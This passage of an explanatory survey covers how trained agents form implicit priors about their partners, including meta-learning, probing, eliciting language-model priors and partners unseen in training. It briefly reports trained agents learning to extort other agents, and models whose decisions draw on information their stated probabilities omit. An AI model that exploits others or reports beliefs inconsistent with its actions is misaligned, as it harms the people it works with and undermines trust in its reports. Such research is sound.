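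The belief network is trained through a decoder that uses the numbers that make up the belief to predict the partner's remaining actions in the episode. Those actions are available in training because the episode has already finished. A penalty keeps each new belief close to the previous one unless the change improves the predictions. The agent always starts an episode with the same bell curve for every number. Each part of this curve gets its meaning only from the partners sampled in training.

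The policy network receives the current situation and the whole belief, including its uncertainty, so it can learn when to give up some reward for more information about a partner. Rewards train only the policy network, so Zintgraf and colleagues could check whether learning to predict the partner is enough to produce useful beliefs.

The first game is the Game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point. If neither does, each loses 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 8. Depending on the partner's type, it swerves once the agent has swerved one, two or three times in a row. Over 13 rounds, the best plan is to keep swerving until the partner does too, which reveals its type. From then on, the agent should swerve only as many times as it takes to make the partner swerve, and go straight when it does.

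MeLIBA learned this plan with one number for character and one for mental state. The character number separated the three types within a round or two of when their behaviour first differed, and the mental-state number tracked how often the agent had swerved. Performance dropped without the mental-state number. But RL², a standard recurrent agent without a separate belief network, also learned the optimal plan quickly, so this game did not require the extra structure.

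It helped more in a second game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a 10-by-10 grid and take them to the bank of the same colour. One type of partner prefers the first colour, another prefers the second, and a third alternates between them. The agent does best if it works out which coins its partner will leave. Averaged over three training runs, MeLIBA scored 10.1, RL² scored 7.7 and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3. This time MeLIBA did equally well without the mental-state number, even though the third type of partner kept switching its preferred colour.

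RL² could in principle represent the optimal strategy for the coin game, but training didn't find it. An agent may therefore fail to learn the best policy for a population, even one with only three members. In both games, the agents met the same types of partner in testing as in training, so the results show how well they used their prior, but not how they would do with unfamiliar types.

### When the sample of partners is limited

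Designers usually have a limited set of training partners and hope that it represents a larger group. The optimal policy for J, however, treats the training set as if it were the whole group. If 1% of a large group are type R and a designer draws 100 training partners from it at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them is type R. The prior then gives that type a probability of zero.

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, ask how many training tasks an agent needs to behave near-optimally on the full distribution. They propose estimating that distribution from the sampled tasks, then training on the estimate, which can also generate tasks outside the sample. The number of tasks their guarantee requires depends on the distribution's dimension, roughly how many independent ways the tasks can vary. If partners differ only in speed,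 a modest sample may be enough, but the sample has to grow if they also differ in skill, habits and willingness to wait.

Networks sometimes fill the gaps in a training sample without explicit instruction. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, to work out a hidden rule from examples. Each rule multiplies eight numbers by eight weights and adds the results, plus some noise. They drew the weights for a fixed set of rules from a bell curve, trained the network on those rules, and tested it on new ones drawn the same way.

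They compared each network with two ideal forecasters. The first assumes that the hidden rule is in the training set, which makes it optimal for the training objective. The second allows for any rule from the bell curve, which amounts to ridge regression, a standard statistical method. With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the first forecaster and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards the second. The effect of further training on the same rules changed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below the threshold, more training generally pulled the network towards the first forecaster. Above it, more training pulled the network towards the second, even though the first would have scored better in training.

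Raventós and colleagues call this "non-Bayesian" because the network no longer follows the prior given by its training set, though it does behave like a Bayesian forecaster with a broader prior that covers the source of the training rules. The network also beat a version of the first forecaster that the researchers had blurred by the best possible amount, so it had learned more than a blurred memory of those rules. Adding capacity to smaller networks raised the threshold, and weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, lowered it.

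An agent trained with enough varied partners might therefore cope with some it has never met. But the new rules in this experiment were drawn from the same bell curve as the old ones. In the kitchen study by Mon-Williams and colleagues, where partners wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 timesteps, the closest equivalent is a partner who waits five timesteps rather than fifteen. The thresholds probably don't carry over to partners either, because they changed with the number of weights in a rule and with the network's size and settings.

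The length of training can also change the prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the same two kinds of ideal forecaster on three types of task. In one, the network has to estimate the mix of colours in an urn from balls drawn from it. It can compare the draws with the urns it was trained on, or count the colours, which works for any urn. With few urns in training, networks behaved as if they had memorised them, and with many they counted. With an intermediate number, they often began by counting and came to rely on the remembered urns as training went on.

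Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Networks learn counting sooner because it is simpler, but remembering the urns fits the training data better and replaces counting if training lasts long enough. A model of this trade-off with only three fitted parameters predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights. If agents learn about partners in the same way, two agents trained on the same partner population could have different implicit priors just because one trained for longer.

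The two studies leave it unclear whether a network trained on enough variety would eventually narrow its prior too. Raventós and colleagues saw no return to the training set above their threshold, even after two million steps. But Wurgaft and colleagues find that the time before networks fall back on memorised tasks rises faster than the number of tasks, so two million steps may have been too few.

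### When learning about a partner doesn't pay

An agent may also ignore a type that its training population did contain. In the 99-to-1 example, the agent needs to see four Bs before it should switch. If training episodes last only four rounds, it never gets to use what it has learned, and the best policy is always to choose A. If this agent later plays 50 rounds with a type R partner, it may keep choosing A in every round. It would look as if its prior gave type R a probability of zero, but the actual reason is that training never rewarded it for responding to Bs.

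Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this effect with two levers. One always gives a reward of zero. The other has a different average reward in each episode, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, so pulling it usually gives a negative reward. The best policy is never to pull the second lever unless its average reward varies enough between episodes, its rewards are not too noisy, and enough rounds remain for the agent to benefit from what it learns.

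Some recurrent agents learned to explore and adapt, while others learned to always choose the safe lever, even in episodes where the second one was better. As the theory predicts, longer episodes made learning worthwhile in more situations. Lange and Sprekeler warn that a strategy trained for one episode length may not work well for another.

Chance also affects what an agent learns. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on a task where exploring was only slightly better than not exploring. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, but some learned to explore and others never tried the second lever. A designer who trains a single agent under such conditions can't tell from the population alone whether it will explore.

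### Testing for consistent beliefs

An agent can earn nearly as much as a Bayesian agent without updating its beliefs in the same way. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in transformers trained on bandit problems. Most of these networks learned to name the best lever from a record of earlier choices and payoffs. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this training should produce posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. A posterior sampler's chance of choosing a lever equals the probability it assigns to that lever being the best. In the two-type example, it would start by choosing B 10% of the time, although always choosing A would earn more on average in that round.

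In one test, the researchers sorted the record by payoff, or replaced the individual payoffs with others that had the same total for each lever. Neither change should affect a Bayesian agent's answer if the payoffs are independent draws of the kind used in these problems.

The other test uses the fact that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to drift in a particular direction. In the 90-to-10 example, the agent gives type R a probability of 10%. It expects to see B with probability 26%, which would raise its estimate to about 31%, and A with probability 74%, which would lower it to about 3%. The weighted average of these estimates is again 10%. A posterior sampler's choices should be stable on average in the same way. To test this, the researchers let versions of the network that could also predict payoffs generate their own continuations of a record.

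All the networks failed the first test in every setting. The versions that could generate continuations failed the second in all but two settings, even though some of them earned almost as much reward as true Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues also built a network that ignores input order, so it passed the sorting test automatically, but it failed the others. They borrowed the idea for the second test from a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes, which found similar violations in general language models such as GPT-4.

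With 5,000 samples per test, even tiny deviations can be statistically significant, so these failures don't mean that the networks chose badly. They are compatible with the close matches that Mikulik and colleagues found when they measured average behaviour over short episodes. But they mean that a network's posterior, like its prior, only approximately describes what it does.

Despite its title, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also reports a gap between a transformer's forecasts and the exact Bayesian forecast. For a transformer trained on 12.8 million sequences, the gap shrank quickly and almost vanished after three or four examples. It was therefore largest at the start, when an agent has to rely most on its prior. These first few observations may be the ones that matter when an agent meets a new person.

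Average scores can't answer the question either, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out for forecasting. They are least informative about rare partners. In the 99-to-1 example, an agent that always chooses A earns 0.794 points a round, and one with full information about partner types earns 0.8. With type R partners, the first agent earns 0.2 and the second 0.8. Training noise can easily hide the 0.006 difference in the overall average, so an agent could appear to have finished learning while still treating every type R partner as type L.

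## What trained agents represent about their partners

Training partners can differ in many ways, but an agent benefits from telling two partners apart only if it should treat them differently. The facts the network represents about a partner therefore depend on the task as well as on the partner population.

Training gives an agent a reason to remember what kind of partner it has only if the agent can use that information. Suppose half of its partners are good at preparing ingredients and half are good at serving soup. The team makes 10 soups an episode when the partner does the job it is good at, and 6 when it does the other one. If the agent chooses the partner's job, knowing the partner's strength raises the average from 8 soups to 10. If the partner always prepares ingredients, the average is 8 whether or not the agent knows, unless it can use the information in some other way.

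### Partners who differ in speed

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested this idea with the partners described earlier, which wait between 1 and 9 timesteps between actions. Each partner has two networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving soup, and does one job at a time. An extra action lets the agent set the partner's job at any timestep. The agent is a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. It learns only from rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps towards a delivery. Unlike MeLIBA's belief network, it is not rewarded for predicting its partner.

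In testing, the delays were 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 timesteps. Delays of 2 and 3 had also occurred in training, 8 lies between two training values, and 0 and 10 are each one timestep outside the training range. The test partners were therefore only slightly unfamiliar, and none was as slow as a person who waits fifteen timesteps.

Across five layouts, this agent made more soup than either an agent without memory or a recurrent agent trained with one unchanging partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

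The researchers then recorded the agents' memories during games with 46 partners and fitted linear probes to them. These are simple classifiers that predict a fact from weighted sums of the numbers in memory. Here, they predicted the partner's speed at one of the jobs. At the start of an episode, when the agent had not yet seen its partner do anything, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. They became more accurate as the episode went on.

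The most important comparison is with another recurrent agent, which trained with the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs. The partners still changed jobs halfway through, so this agent could see them do both. Yet its memory contained much less information about their speeds, even less than the memory of the agent that had trained with a single partner. Training with varied partners was therefore not enough to make the agent represent the differences between them.

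The agent's own speed mattered too. Mon-Williams and colleagues gave it a delay of two timesteps. When it was faster, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's traits, and when it was slower, it struggled to learn an effective policy. They also kept only the best of five training runs for each layout, so the results show that this kind of training can produce partner representations, but not how reliably it does so.

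The finding suggests that an implicit prior can leave out human traits that the designer deliberately included in the training partners. Suppose the partners differ in how much they mind someone blocking their way, but all keep working at the same pace, and the reward counts only soups. The agent then has no reason to learn which partners mind. Inspecting the partner population would reveal both patient and irritable partners, but the trained agent would treat them alike.

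### Changing partners and unseen partners

In a second experiment, the partner's speeds changed at an unpredictable moment during half of the training episodes, so such changes were part of the agent's prior. In testing, the change always came halfway through a 600-timestep episode. A partner who had been fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving became slow at preparing and fast at serving. Soup production dropped and then recovered, and the agent moved the partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The contents of the agent's memory also came to resemble those from episodes in which the partner was fast at serving throughout.

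In a third experiment, the agents could not see their partner. They perceived only their own square, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. The partners prepared ingredients with randomness that ranged from almost none to almost complete. With six new partners, these "blind" agents made an average of 9.43 soups an episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

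The 5.8 is the more useful comparison, because an agent that sees one square at a time needs memory just to track its own work, and without it would probably have done badly with any partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents also model their partners. The scores are consistent with this conclusion, but they don't rule out a single routine that works tolerably well with every partner.

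Agents can predict their partners accurately without observing them. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose. The team earns points for correct guesses. Agents that trained together scored between 9.6 and 10.0 with normal observations, and between 8.9 and 9.2 with none. They had settled on conventions that made each agent predictable. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed programs, every version's score fell to between 4.0 and 4.8.

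The researchers then trained new agents alongside two programs that repeated a cycle of actions, starting from a random point each time. The programs did not adapt, so no convention could help. Recurrent agents learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle, agents without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed to predict the programs. The same networks had ignored their partners in the first version of the game.

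Adding a training goal can also affect what an agent represents. Zhang and colleagues could decode a partner's skill from an agent that also learned to predict the game's next state, but not from a self-play agent.

### How random opponents led to cooperation

In these games, all players have the same goal. When their interests differ, an agent's assumptions about its partners can affect whether it cooperates at all.

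Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a random memory-one strategy, in which each move depends only on the previous round. Five probabilities were drawn at random for each of these opponents, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agent had to infer from play what kind of opponent it faced.

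The learning agents came to cooperate with one another. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the random opponents, or kept them but identified each opponent at the start, by giving the agent either the five numbers or a signal that it was facing another learner. The second result is especially informative because the population stayed the same, but the agents no longer had to infer who they were playing with.

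The explanation involves extortion in a technical sense. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts Press and Dyson's discovery that some memory-one strategies can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy uses this to take the larger share.

With the payoffs above, for example, an extortioner could cooperate with these probabilities:

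| Outcome of the previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

A player who always cooperates with this extortioner averages 0.43 points a round, while the extortioner averages 1.29, exactly three times as much. A player who always defects soon gets nothing. No strategy earns more than 0.43 against the extortioner in the long run, so a player who only wants to maximise its own points should cooperate despite the unfair split.

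An agent that adapts to its opponent can be extorted. Random memory-one strategies do not change in response to how the agent treats them, so an agent trained against them does best by working out each strategy and playing a best response. Refusing a bad deal would only lose it points. If the agent then meets an extortioner, it treats the extortioner as one more fixed strategy and gives in.

Weis and colleagues checked this in three steps. They first trained an agent only against random strategies and confirmed that it learned to find the best response within an episode. They then fixed its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the points. Finally, they let two such extortioners train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within an episode, and training then reinforced the change.

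Extortion alone would not have this effect. Two copies of the strategy in the table would eventually get stuck in mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after it. The trained extortioners got past this because they were also still adapting to each other. But some pairs trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one of the two methods the researchers tried, later went back to defecting.

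The mechanism comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). In their version, "naive" agents learn by changing their weights between games, and "learning-aware" agents observe this learning over many games and exploit it. Weis and colleagues found that a single kind of agent can play both roles. It adapts quickly within an episode through its memory, so others can extort it, and its weights change slowly enough for it to learn to extort others.

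The random strategies were not meant to resemble anyone, but removing them changed how the agents treated an entirely different kind of opponent. So a designer can't judge a training partner's effect just by asking whether a real person might behave that way. The experiments used small networks, one game, and no human participants, so they don't show whether agents trained this way would cooperate with people.

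### Reading a prior from what an agent does

There are several ways to infer an agent's implicit prior, each of which depends on assumptions about how the agent works. The simplest is to look at its first moves, before it has any evidence about its partner, but these only narrow the prior to a range. The agent may also choose a move for reasons other than what it expects its partner to do. Early in training, the agents in the mixed population of Weis and colleagues opened by trying to extort their opponents. An observer might wrongly infer from their defections that they expected to meet defectors. An opening move can also be a test, as when an HBA agent defects once to learn whether its partner plays tit for tat.

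Another approach is to count the observations needed to change the agent's course. In the earlier example of quick and slow cooks, each still timestep multiplies the odds on "slow" by seven, and the agent fetches the onion itself once those odds pass 1. If it does so after exactly four still timesteps, its prior odds on "slow" were between 1 in 2,401 and 1 in 343.

This calculation assumes that the agent weighs each pause as the experimenter thinks it should. If each pause only triples the agent's odds, the same four timesteps imply prior odds between 1 in 81 and 1 in 27. *PriorProbe* (2026) describes the general problem that different combinations of priors and likelihoods can produce behaviour that an observer can't tell apart. Varying the payoffs would help to distinguish these combinations, but an agent trained with only one set of payoffs may not respond to new ones.

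An agent that never changes its behavior is even harder to interpret, because short training episodes can have the same effect as a prior of zero.

### Reading a prior from memory

Probes can detect information that has not yet affected an agent's actions. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports that one such probe, a linear decoder, could recover other agents' goals from the hidden layers of networks that had trained together to cover different spots on a map. The same agents had come to prefer particular spots, which made them worse at working with unfamiliar partners. An agent whose hidden layers encode its partners' goals may therefore still coordinate poorly with strangers.

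A successful probe also doesn't prove the agent uses the information. In the study by Mon-Williams and colleagues, probes recovered some information about speed even from the agent that had trained with a single partner and never needed to compare speeds. Its memory probably kept traces of recent events, such as how quickly onions arrived, which depend on the partner's speed. A stronger test would be to replace the agent's memory with one from a game with a different partner and see whether it assigns jobs to suit the other partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which an agent starts a new game with its memory of an earlier game with the same partner.

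Experimenters also have to choose which property of a partner to probe for. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that many probes need labelled examples, which bring in information from outside the model. If an agent sorts its partners by how often they block its way, a probe fitted to labels for speed will not reveal this.

Probes are least useful for measuring the prior itself. Before the first observation, the agent's memory contains nothing about its particular partner. The prior lies in the weights, which determine how the memory will change. Any probabilities a probe gives at that point mostly reflect how common each kind of partner was in the probe's own training data. If half of those examples had slow partners, the probe will start at a 50% probability of a slow partner, whatever the agent's prior is.

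### Asking a language model

Another method relies on language models' ability to answer questions. Suppose a model assumes the 90-to-10 mix from the earlier example, in which type L chooses A 80% of the time and type R chooses it 20% of the time. An experimenter shows the model an action and asks which type of partner took it. A program then draws a new action from the type the model named, and the experimenter asks about that action in a fresh conversation.

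If the model names each type with its posterior probability, it will answer "type L" 97% of the time after an A and 69% after a B. Over a long chain of questions, its answers settle at the prior of 90% type L, whatever the first action was. New actions then appear as often as the model predicts, so its posteriors average out to the prior again.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted this procedure from psychology experiments with people. In one case, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and repeated the question. They ran 100 such chains of 12 steps each.

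For six everyday quantities, including lifespans and film lengths, GPT-4's most common answers matched those of people in earlier experiments. The full distributions sometimes differed. For example, people overestimate how long the pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a prior they had recovered could predict new answers. They asked GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein affects a gene and compared its judgments with those of Bayesian models that used either the recovered prior or a uniform one. For proteins that activate the gene, the correlation was 0.86 with the recovered prior and 0.85 with the uniform prior. For proteins that suppress it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. Overall, the recovered prior was only modestly better than the uniform one.

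The method relies on the model sampling its answers from a posterior. If the model in the two-type example always names the more likely type, it will answer "type L" after either action. The chain then suggests a prior of 100% instead of 90%.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed how this can produce a false prior. Zhu and Griffiths had found that GPT-4 seemed to expect coins to land almost always on heads or almost always on tails. But a model that has no prior and repeats the proportion of heads it has just seen would give the same result. If the model is given 10 simulated flips at each step, eventually all 10 will match, and the chain can't change after that.

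Cui and Yu suggest starting the chains from different values. If the final distribution depends on the start, the model isn't sampling from a posterior. GPT-4o mini failed this test with coins, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed and gave answers centred on a fair coin. All the models passed with lifespans. But a model can pass without sampling from a posterior, because one that always outputs the more likely type gives the same wrong answer of 100% from any starting point.

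The program that generates the new actions uses the experimenter's assumptions about how each type behaves. If the model's assumptions differ, the chain may settle on something other than the model's prior, even if the model samples correctly. *PriorProbe* raises this objection to iterated learning with people.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, worked from the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers instead of using chains. They used questions about social groups that the accompanying text doesn't contain enough information to answer. Each had one answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". They then looked for the single distribution over these three options that best explains the model's answers to all the questions about a topic such as religion.

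In tests on three small models, similar scores on a standard measure of bias came from different tendencies. One version of Google's Gemma 3 had similar scores for disability and religion. On questions about disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both other answers. On questions about religion, it mostly chose "unknown" but leaned towards the stereotype when it didn't.

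Cheng and colleagues stress that the distribution they recover summarises the model's behaviour and isn't stored in the model as such. They also assume that the questions contain no evidence either way, so their estimate is close to an average of the model's answers and describes its default response to a group. The estimate doesn't measure how readily the model would revise that response after learning about a particular person.

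The most direct approach is to ask a model how likely something is, but its answer may have little to do with how it acts. Yamin and colleagues tested this with medical cases, asking models in separate conversations for the probability that a patient had a condition and for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability reflects all of a model's relevant information, its decisions should not help predict which patients with the same stated probability are actually ill. They did help, so the models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities left out. The gap was small for the strongest models. An assistant's description of the users it expects could be tested the same way, by checking whether its decisions reveal anything about users that the description leaves out.

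## What goes wrong with partners outside the training population

An agent that has rarely trained with people like its new partner will be slow to recognise them. If it has never trained with anyone like them, but each of their actions is one a familiar partner might have taken, it will mistake them for whichever familiar type fits best. If they do something no training partner ever did, training does not determine how the network will respond. Experiments with unfamiliar partners often don't separate these three problems.

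### Partners who were rare in training

An ideal agent adapts fairly quickly even to partners of a type that was very rare in training. In the earlier example, type L partners choose goal A 80% of the time and type R partners choose it 20% of the time. When one training partner in 100 is type R, the agent takes an average of 6.7 rounds to start choosing B with such a partner. Each B multiplies the odds on type R by four, so when only one training partner in a million is type R, the agent needs to see just ten more Bs than As, which takes about 17 rounds.

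A trained network can do much worse, because it may never meet a rare type of partner. If training lasts 100,000 episodes, a one-in-a-million type has a 90% chance of never appearing.

### Partners who fit no type

If a partner's type is absent from the prior, the posterior assigns all its probability to wrong types. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates within a set of hypotheses as observations accumulate. This set depends on the prior's support and the true distribution of the observations. If the truth is in the support, the set contains only the truth. Otherwise, it may contain several hypotheses, and the posterior may never settle on fixed probabilities for them.

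Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe where the posterior goes when the observations are independent of each other. Given some technical conditions, it concentrates on whatever in the support is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(partner, type) = Σ<sub>actions</sub> P(action | partner) × log [ P(action | partner) ÷ P(action | type) ]

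For each action, the logarithm compares the partner's real probability of taking it with its probability under the type. The sum averages these comparisons, weighting each one by the partner's real probability of taking that action. The divergence is zero if the two probabilities match for every action, and infinite if the partner sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under the type.

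Under Bayes' rule, each action the partner takes multiplies the odds between two types by the ratio of the probabilities assigned to it under the two types. The log odds in favor of the closer type therefore grow each round, on average, by the difference between the two types' divergences from the partner's behavior. Even a tiny difference accumulates, so the closest type eventually has almost all of the probability, however badly it fits.

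Suppose an agent with the 90-to-10 prior meets someone who chooses A at random 55% of the time. The divergence is 0.16 for type L and 0.30 for type R, using natural logarithms, so type L is closer. In 1,000 rounds, this person chooses A about 550 times and B about 450 times. Each A multiplies the odds on type L by four and each B divides them by four, so the 100 extra As multiply the odds by 4^100. The additional observations make the agent practically certain that its partner is type L, so it expects A 80% of the time, even though the true rate is 55%.

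In the original game, this mistake doesn't affect the agent's score, because A is the best choice with this person too. The mistake would lower its score if the agent could also take a safe option worth 0.6 points a round, whatever its partner does. Choosing A earns 0.55 with this person, but the agent expects 0.8, so it would choose A over the safe option.

If the agent can still see its partner's choices after taking the safe option, its best policy in training is to take that option only when it is unsure of the partner's type. With the 90-to-10 prior, this happens when it has seen exactly two more Bs than As. This becomes rarer as the evidence for type L grows, and eventually the agent stops taking the safe option permanently.

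A partner who strictly alternates between A and B causes a different problem. Each A cancels out a B, so the odds return to where they started after every two moves. The agent keeps choosing A and matches its partner half the time, indefinitely. The theorem about independent observations doesn't apply, because each choice depends on the one before, but simple arithmetic is enough to show this. A person would spot the pattern within a few rounds, but the agent can't, because the order of the choices carries no information under either of the partner types it considers.

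If a partner chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent's posterior never settles. Both types fit equally well, and each round multiplies or divides the odds by four with equal probability, so the odds wander without limit. The agent is sometimes almost sure that its partner is type L and sometimes almost sure of type R. Someone reading the posterior might conclude that the partner keeps switching types, as HBA's posteriors seemed to show for visitors at the Royal Society exhibition.

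### Behaviour that training never produced

Suppose a partner chooses a third goal, C, which no training partner chose. Both divergences are infinite, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The network will still act, because it can turn any input into an output. But its action depends on how its weights happen to handle an unfamiliar input, and two networks that behave identically throughout training may respond differently.

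No sharp line separates misreading a partner from extrapolating. The alternating partner only chooses A or B, so an ideal agent always has a well-defined posterior. But after 50 rounds, fewer than two training episodes in a million contain as many As as Bs. A network that has learned to track the difference between the two counts will probably keep behaving like the ideal agent, but one that has learned some other rule that works on common histories may not. Berk's result describes what the training objective rewards, and a real network follows it only as far as the network generalises correctly.

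### Training on half of the possible partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) tests what happens when the training population leaves out a whole region of possible behaviour. It uses two games, each with 120 possible partners.

In the first game, two players each pick one of five levers and score a point if they match. Neither player may pick a lever again until they have used all five. Each partner repeats one fixed order, such as 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. In the second game, a speaker can see which of five landmarks holds a reward and sends one of five messages to a listener, who then picks a landmark. Each partner uses its own code, with one message for each landmark. An episode lasts 50 steps in both games, so a perfect score is 50, and random play scores about 10.

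The researchers first trained recurrent agents with a random half of the partners and tested them with the other half. The best agents, which received their own last action and reward as inputs, scored about 35 in each game and improved during the episode. Agents that did not receive the reward scored below random play because they could not tell whether their choices suited the partner.

Holding out a random half of the partners is an easy test. In the second game, for example, each possible pairing of a message with a landmark occurs in 24 of the 120 codes, so a random 60 training codes almost certainly include every pairing, and the new partners combine these familiar pairings in new ways.

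In the harder test, Charakorn and colleagues trained the agents on a skewed population. For the first game, they put similar lever orders together in the training half. For the second, they sorted the codes, written as lists of numbers from 0 to 4, and trained only on the first half. In numerical order, this leaves out every code that begins with 3 or 4, so some pairings never occur in training. The agents' training scores held up in both games, but their scores with unseen partners fell significantly.

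A designer who looked only at training scores would therefore have missed the problem. The agents had learned to adapt to their training partners by relying on regularities that did not hold for the other half of the population. Agents trained with 15, 30 or 45 randomly chosen partners also did worse with new partners than agents trained with 60.

The agents extrapolated well in some ways. Those trained on 50-step episodes performed steadily for 500 steps. They also coped when the partner changed during an episode, which had never happened in training. Once an agent has worked out a partner's whole code, a different code contradicts every hypothesis it has left, so Bayes' rule gives no guidance. The agents adapted anyway, but in the second game they adapted more slowly to later partners than to the first. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to treat a blank memory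 as the sign of a new partner.

The agents even did fairly well with partners that had been learning by trial and error, scoring about 33 in the lever game and 26 in the other. So unfamiliar kinds of partners were not always harder for the agents than familiar kinds that had been left out of training.

### When unfamiliar partners are easier

A fall in score also doesn't reliably measure how unfamiliar a partner is, because new partners may be easier or harder to play with for other reasons. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an experiment in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

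The researchers created 480 partners with memory-one strategies, like the random opponents in the experiments by Weis and colleagues. The "cooperating" partners cooperated with probabilities between 0.5 and 1, and the "defecting" ones with probabilities between 0 and 0.5. Unlike the agents discussed so far, both players updated their weights after each batch of test games. The score was the agent's total reward over a series of these updates.

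Kim and colleagues compared their method, Meta-MAPG, with an earlier one, Meta-PG. Both train an agent's starting weights so that the agent will adapt well. Meta-MAPG also accounts for how the agent's play will affect what its partner learns, while Meta-PG treats the partner's learning as something the agent can't influence.

| Method | Partners from the training distribution | Partners from a different distribution |
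|---|---|---|
| Meta-MAPG | 13.77 | 11.12 |
| Meta-PG | 6.13 | 7.60 |

Meta-MAPG scored 19% lower with the less familiar partners, while Meta-PG scored 24% higher. The new partners were probably easier to earn points from, for example because more of them cooperated, since unfamiliarity itself is unlikely to have helped Meta-PG. If they were easier for both methods, unfamiliarity lowered Meta-MAPG's score by more than 19%. A fairer test would compare each agent with one trained on the new partners, which would show how well an agent could score with them.

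The two groups of partners also overlapped, though less than in the standard test. Kim and colleagues separated them more cleanly in a second experiment, in which the agent and its partner each controlled one leg of a simulated running robot. The partners had practised running left, and the pair had to learn to run right. Training used partners with up to 300 rounds of practice, and testing used partners with at least 475. Both meta-trained agents did better than agents without meta-training, but this time Meta-MAPG had little advantage over Meta-PG. The partner was already learning to increase the shared reward, so there was less to gain from influencing it.

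### Searching for natural movements that make a robot fail

Testing an agent with a random sample of new partners can miss the ones that cause the worst failures. The alternative is to search for those partners deliberately, but an unrestricted search mostly finds behaviour that no person would show. For example, a robot that helps people dress doesn't need to cope with someone who thrashes about in exactly the way most likely to make it fail.

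He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, therefore look for movements that are both natural and harmful. Their method, RIGID, starts with a robot trained to help a simulated person. It then fixes the robot's policy and trains a new simulated person to maximise:

− R(robot, person) − λ × D(person, original person)

R is the reward that the robot and the person earn together, so the first term favours people with whom the robot does badly. D measures how much the new person's movements differ from the original's, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The new person sabotages the task if λ is zero and moves almost exactly like the original if λ is very large.

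RIGID estimates D by training another network, called a discriminator, to tell the two people's movements apart. It scores naturalness as the share of the new person's movements that the discriminator attributes to the original person. It measures how harmful the movements are by reversing the robot's reward and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1.

Repeating the search with many values of λ gives a set of points, each with a naturalness score and a harm score. The outermost points form the "natural-adversarial frontier", which shows the worst performance found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under this curve means a more robust robot. Small changes in λ sometimes produce sudden changes in movement, so RIGID samples more values around them, and one frontier takes 54 separate training runs.

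He and colleagues applied RIGID to a robot arm that scratches an itch for a seated person. The itch is on either the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows where. The robot succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with. But RIGID found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, including some in which the robot hit the person's head.

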